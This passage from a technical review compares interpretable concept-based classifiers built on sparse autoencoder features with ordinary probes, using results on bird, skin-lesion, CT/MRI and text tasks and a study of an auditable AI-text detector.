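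| eel | tench | 79.322% | 79.328% |
| goose | flamingo | 79.322% | 79.326% |

On 50,000 test images, these changes amount to net gains of zero, three and two images. So the edits did almost no harm, but did little beyond correcting the chosen photograph. Three selected examples don't show how often the method succeeds. The method also needed labelled training data to find safe step sizes, so reading the explanation alone wasn't enough.

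### Shortcuts that an edit can't reach

People can delete a shortcut only if it appears among the classifier's concepts. AnyBottle copies its teacher's shortcuts, and Stammer and colleagues didn't test with users whether its short list of concepts makes those shortcuts easier to spot. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the dictionary, even if the teacher relies on it.

Deleting a shortcut copied from the teacher and then rerunning the selection might not help. If "water" explained the teacher's answers for boats, the selection would favour whichever remaining feature best explains those answers. That could be "harbour", much as "bamboo" replaced "forest" in the retrained bird classifier. Someone would have to correct the teacher or exclude the whole group of related features.

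A well-named concept can also hide a shortcut, because people can't see how the model computes the concept's value from the image. De Santis and colleagues say that researchers still lack a systematic way to check for this. If a "gull" feature responds partly to the sea, editing the classifier's head can turn the feature off but can't change what it responds to.

Information leakage can also undermine edits, because correcting one concept's value leaves any leaked information in the others. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) finds that this is a particular problem for images unlike the training data when a classifier lets information bypass its concepts. That information still influences the prediction after a person corrects the concepts, and it can be misleading on unfamiliar images. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, each correction replaces the concept's whole value with a constant,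 so the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar images approaches its accuracy on familiar ones as a person corrects more concepts.

### What people do with editable concepts

Many tests of editing use known labels to simulate the person. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) instead gave real users a slider for each concept and updated the classifier's answer as the users moved it. In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images. In the other, 104 non-professionals played blackjack with suggestions from a classifier that read the cards, and half of these players could use the sliders.

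| Study | People with sliders | People who used them | Edits | Edits that changed the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | 12 | 7 | 93 | 14 |
| Blackjack | 52 | 23 | 243 | 29 |

Many of the edits seem to have been experiments, since people in the blackjack study moved the concept back close to its original value in 60 of the 243 cases. Concept explanations brought people's answers closer to the classifier's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Showing the concepts without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. Furby and colleagues also found that editing often increased trust in the classifier, sometimes when that trust wasn't warranted.

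Some of the earlier studies they review had more encouraging results. In one, users of a document recommender edited its concepts and improved its accuracy by 20% to 47%. In another, people chose which concepts to remove from a classifier after the correlations in its images had changed. Their choices worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than fine-tuning.

The skin and blackjack classifiers learned their concepts from labels with agreed meanings, such as the total value of a player's cards, which the player can check by looking at the table. Someone editing DN-CBM's "clic" feature would first have to work out what it responds to.

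## Does the approach work for medical images and text?

Most of the results so far come from photographs of animals and everyday objects. CLIP is less reliable on the specialised concepts that doctors use, so a dictionary learned from medical images might work better than a word list. Text is a useful test because researchers have long trained ordinary classifiers on the internal activations of language models, and these classifiers are a strong baseline for learned features.

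### Skin lesions

De Santis and colleagues tested Mechanistic CBM on ISIC2018, a set of about 10,000 training and 1,500 test images of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes. Because some classes are much larger than others, a classifier can be accurate overall while missing most cases of a rare disease. Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight by averaging the seven class accuracies, so guessing scores about 14%.

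The researchers found no public classifier for these images, so they trained a ResNet-50 as the black box. The table compares balanced accuracy when about five concepts explain each class score (NCC 5) with mean balanced accuracy for 10 to 30 concepts, calculated from their reported averages.

| Method | NCC 5 | Mean, NCC 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (no limit) | 75.4% | |
| Mechanistic CBM | 70.1% | 71.8% |
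| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 39.9% | 55.5% |

Mechanistic CBM leads by more than five points when explanations are short, but VLG-CBM catches up when they are longer. VLG-CBM's concepts may not be good ones, because De Santis and colleagues found that language models often proposed concepts for this task that aren't visible in the images, such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". The classifier may still benefit from whatever the object detector marks for these concepts, as with "bird pizza".

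DN-CBM does badly even with 10 to 30 concepts. As with the birds, this is probably because neither its dictionary nor its encoder was made for the task.

Mechanistic CBM's concepts are also less reliable here than on birds. Its concept layer ranked an image with a concept above one without it 80.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for birds. For the worst tenth of the concepts, the figure was 67.0%. These figures again measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with a dermatologist.

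AnyBottle needed far more features for skin lesions than for most everyday photographs. Stammer and colleagues report that it needed 135 features to reach 90% of the classifier's full accuracy on skin lesions, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the everyday datasets. They attribute this to the difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak, noisy teacher.

They also think the original dictionary, learned from web images, suits skin lesions poorly. Fine-tuning it on the task supports this, since the gap to the teacher shrank from 12.4 points to 2.2, although the number of features rose from 358 to 447. Reducing each feature to "on" or "off" widened the gap to 4.6 points, so the exact strength of features seems to matter more here than on most of the everyday datasets.

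Some of the selected features don't describe the lesion. One is named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin" and another "pale normal skin with fine light micro-texture", and their top-activating images vary considerably. A dermatologist could reasonably ask why either feature should affect a diagnosis.

### CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from two frozen encoders, BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, which was trained on general ones. The researchers report that ten of the autoencoder features recover up to 87.8% of downstream performance.

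The 87.8% is a ratio of ROC-AUC scores, not the share of images classified correctly. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. On the anatomy recognition tasks, the full BiomedParse embedding scored 0.907 and ten features scored about 0.80. Since guessing scores 0.5, a more informative measure is how much of the embedding's advantage over guessing the ten features keep.

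| Input | ROC-AUC | Share of 0.907 | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BiomedParse embedding | 0.907 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten learned features | 0.80 | 88% | 73% |
| Features from an untrained encoder | 0.61–0.65 | 67–72% | 26–37% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 55% | 0% |

Ten features therefore keep roughly three quarters of the useful signal, a good result for such a short list. Without the ten-feature limit, the best BiomedParse dictionary reached only 90.2% of the embedding's score, so most of the loss came from the dictionary rather than from shortening the list. For DINOv3, ten features reached 82.4%.

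The untrained encoder serves as a control. Autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its embeddings, about as much as for BiomedParse's, but the resulting features were much worse for recognising anatomy. Good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features are medically meaningful.

The multimodal model MedGemma described the 100 features per encoder that scored best on an automatic measure of organ consistency. In a separate run, MedGemma was given each feature's images and ranked the true description against four from other features. It ranked the true one first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, where guessing would average 20. This test is fairly easy, because a description of a knee is simple to rule out for pictures of a liver. No clinicians checked the features, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. Their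 scans also exclude pathological cases, so the study can't show whether the dictionaries contain signs of disease.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, addresses disease directly, using records from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on embeddings of the scans, the radiology reports and the laboratory results. At the hospital where they developed the method, they tested each of 4,285 features against 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. Of these, 397 were associated with a higher risk of at least one diagnosis after a strict correction for the number of tests.

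Most of the 4,463 associations recurred in other patients: 69.3% in new patients from the same hospital, 74.3% at a community hospital, and 54.7% at the Mayo Clinic, where the researchers could test only the scans and reports. But after adjustment for age, sex, smoking and related concepts, only 26.8% of the original associations remained at the first hospital. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 79% of its associations, probably because many serious illnesses cause such fluid.

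Holland and colleagues then tested whether the concepts add information to what doctors already measure. For 21 diagnoses, they built a model from markers in the published literature, such as low albumin. Adding ten learned concepts per diagnosis raised the average ROC-AUC on held-out patients from 0.749 to 0.774. Predictions for blood and infectious diseases were among those that improved most, while predictions for dementia didn't improve. The gain shows that the encoders had picked up useful information that the published markers miss. However, the comparison didn't include a model that combined the published markers with the raw embeddings, so we can't tell whether splitting the embedding into features was necessary to use that information.

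The concept associated with the most diagnoses is also one of the hardest to interpret. It comes from the CT images and predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, 52 of them after adjustment. It often appears in patients whose gallbladder has been removed, but the removal doesn't explain its predictions, and Holland and colleagues call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". A doctor could use its value to estimate risk but couldn't tell a patient what it means.

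Other concepts have clearer names, though a language model both wrote and tested the descriptions. Some descriptions had to combine several distinct findings. The reports yielded much finer concepts than the scans (3,315 features compared with 343), even though a report only summarizes the scan. For medical images, the encoder may therefore limit the dictionary more than the autoencoder does.

### Do learned features beat ordinary probes on text?

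In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The inputs were the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with a sparsity penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Five baselines used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

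Reporting only the best test result from many SAE probes would overstate how well the probes work. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation performance for each task, as a practitioner would, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the candidate methods improved test results. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

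This might be expected when data are plentiful. The features should help most in difficult conditions, where a probe on thousands of raw coordinates can easily fit noise. The researchers tested four such conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful average gain |
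| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | no gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | eight tasks with changes such as another language or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A feature can detect less than its description suggests. One described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the ROC-AUC dropped to 0.64 because the feature doesn't activate on the French phrase at all.

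Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline may explain part of it. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in the text instead of its value on the last token. SAE probes then beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also draw on the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the positive and negative studies use different features and classifiers, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

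The gap also appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations built from known features. The best autoencoder's features detected the true ones with an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations scored 0.974. Because the true features are known, noisy labels or badly chosen tasks can't explain the difference.

### Equal accuracy with fewer inputs

These results count against the claim that learned features make classifiers more accurate. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can make relevant information easier to find but can't add any. On these tasks, classifiers that used its features rarely did better than a probe.

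A separate claim is that learned features allow the same accuracy with fewer, readable inputs. To support it, the classifier must come close to the accuracy of a strong black box, use a short list of features, and have descriptions that predict when those features are active. Matching the probe's accuracy then counts as a success, because the probe offers only weights on thousands of unnamed coordinates. Readable features help people who have to check or justify decisions, but someone who only needs the predictions can use the probe.

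AnyBottle's text results mainly support this second claim. Stammer and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B to sort news articles into four topics (AG News) and sentences from biomedical abstracts into five roles, such as "methods" (PubMed). They compared AnyBottle with a linear probe on the whole dictionary. The description score is a text version of the autointerpretability score.

| Task | Classifier | Features | Balanced accuracy | Description score |
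|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | probe on whole dictionary | 31,477 | 90.4% | 0.33 |
| AG News | AnyBottle | 94 | 90.4% | 0.47 |
| PubMed | probe on whole dictionary | 25,893 | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| PubMed | AnyBottle | 100 | 76.0% | 0.53 |

AnyBottle also came within 0.2 points of its teacher on both tasks. The teacher is a small neural network on the raw activations, so it resembles Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines more than the dictionary probe does. However, the teacher used only the last token's activations, while AnyBottle used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. A teacher that used activations from the whole text might have been harder to match.

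The quality of the short list depends heavily on the teacher. In a second experiment, the teacher was Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model prompted to name the class. It was right about 70% of the time on AG News and 28% on PubMed, where guessing would score 20%. AnyBottle reached 70.5% on AG News with 30 features and 43.8% on PubMed with 23. Probes on the whole dictionary reached 88.3% and 70.9%, so the dictionary contained the information, but selection with this teacher didn't find it. The descriptions also scored poorly, at 0.09 and 0.15.

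### A detector for AI-written text

Readable inputs matter more when a classifier can get someone into trouble, as an AI text detector can. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only features with tested descriptions. They took features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and had a language model describe each one. That language model then read the description and 50 documents and predicted how strongly each document activates the feature. They kept the features whose predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.7 or more and used them as inputs to a sparse logistic regression.

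The next table shows F1 scores for detectors trained on texts from 41 language models, paired with human writing. The first column gives scores on texts similar to the training data, and the other two on unfamiliar collections.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Grammar and style statistics | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
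| Features of the fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of the original model | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| The same, autoencoder adapted to these texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

On the COLING test set, the best readable detector beats the fine-tuned network by 17 points. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause of this gap than the autoencoder, because features taken from the fine-tuned model do just as badly on those texts as the model itself. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary probe on the original model's activations, which might generalise as well as the features do. The result therefore doesn't establish the accuracy gain that Kantamneni and colleagues failed to find. Dugan and colleagues regard interpretability, not accuracy, as the main benefit of such classifiers.

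On a second dataset, of academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, which suggests that the detectors used a shortcut. The feature descriptions helped show what it might be. One feature responds to double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Another responds to the word "thorough". It is debatable whether a formatting habit is a fair reason to flag a review, but an auditor who can see the feature can decide to remove it.

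To test the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite texts to remove a described feature. The resulting change in the detector's output correlated with the feature's calculated importance at about 0.8 for peer reviews and 0.4 to 0.6 for the more varied texts. They also tried to disguise AI-written documents as human. Simply asking for human-sounding text fooled the readable detectors at most 8.7% of the time. Giving the rewriting model the list of active features, three times in a row, succeeded for 60% to 100% of documents, so the list evidently covers most of what the detector uses.

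Even a description with a high score can be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the name never appears elsewhere in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues turned some descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest also matched text that didn't activate the feature. So a reviewer accused of using AI because of the word "potential" might point to an old review of their own that contains the same word but didn't activate the feature, and the description wouldn't explain the difference.
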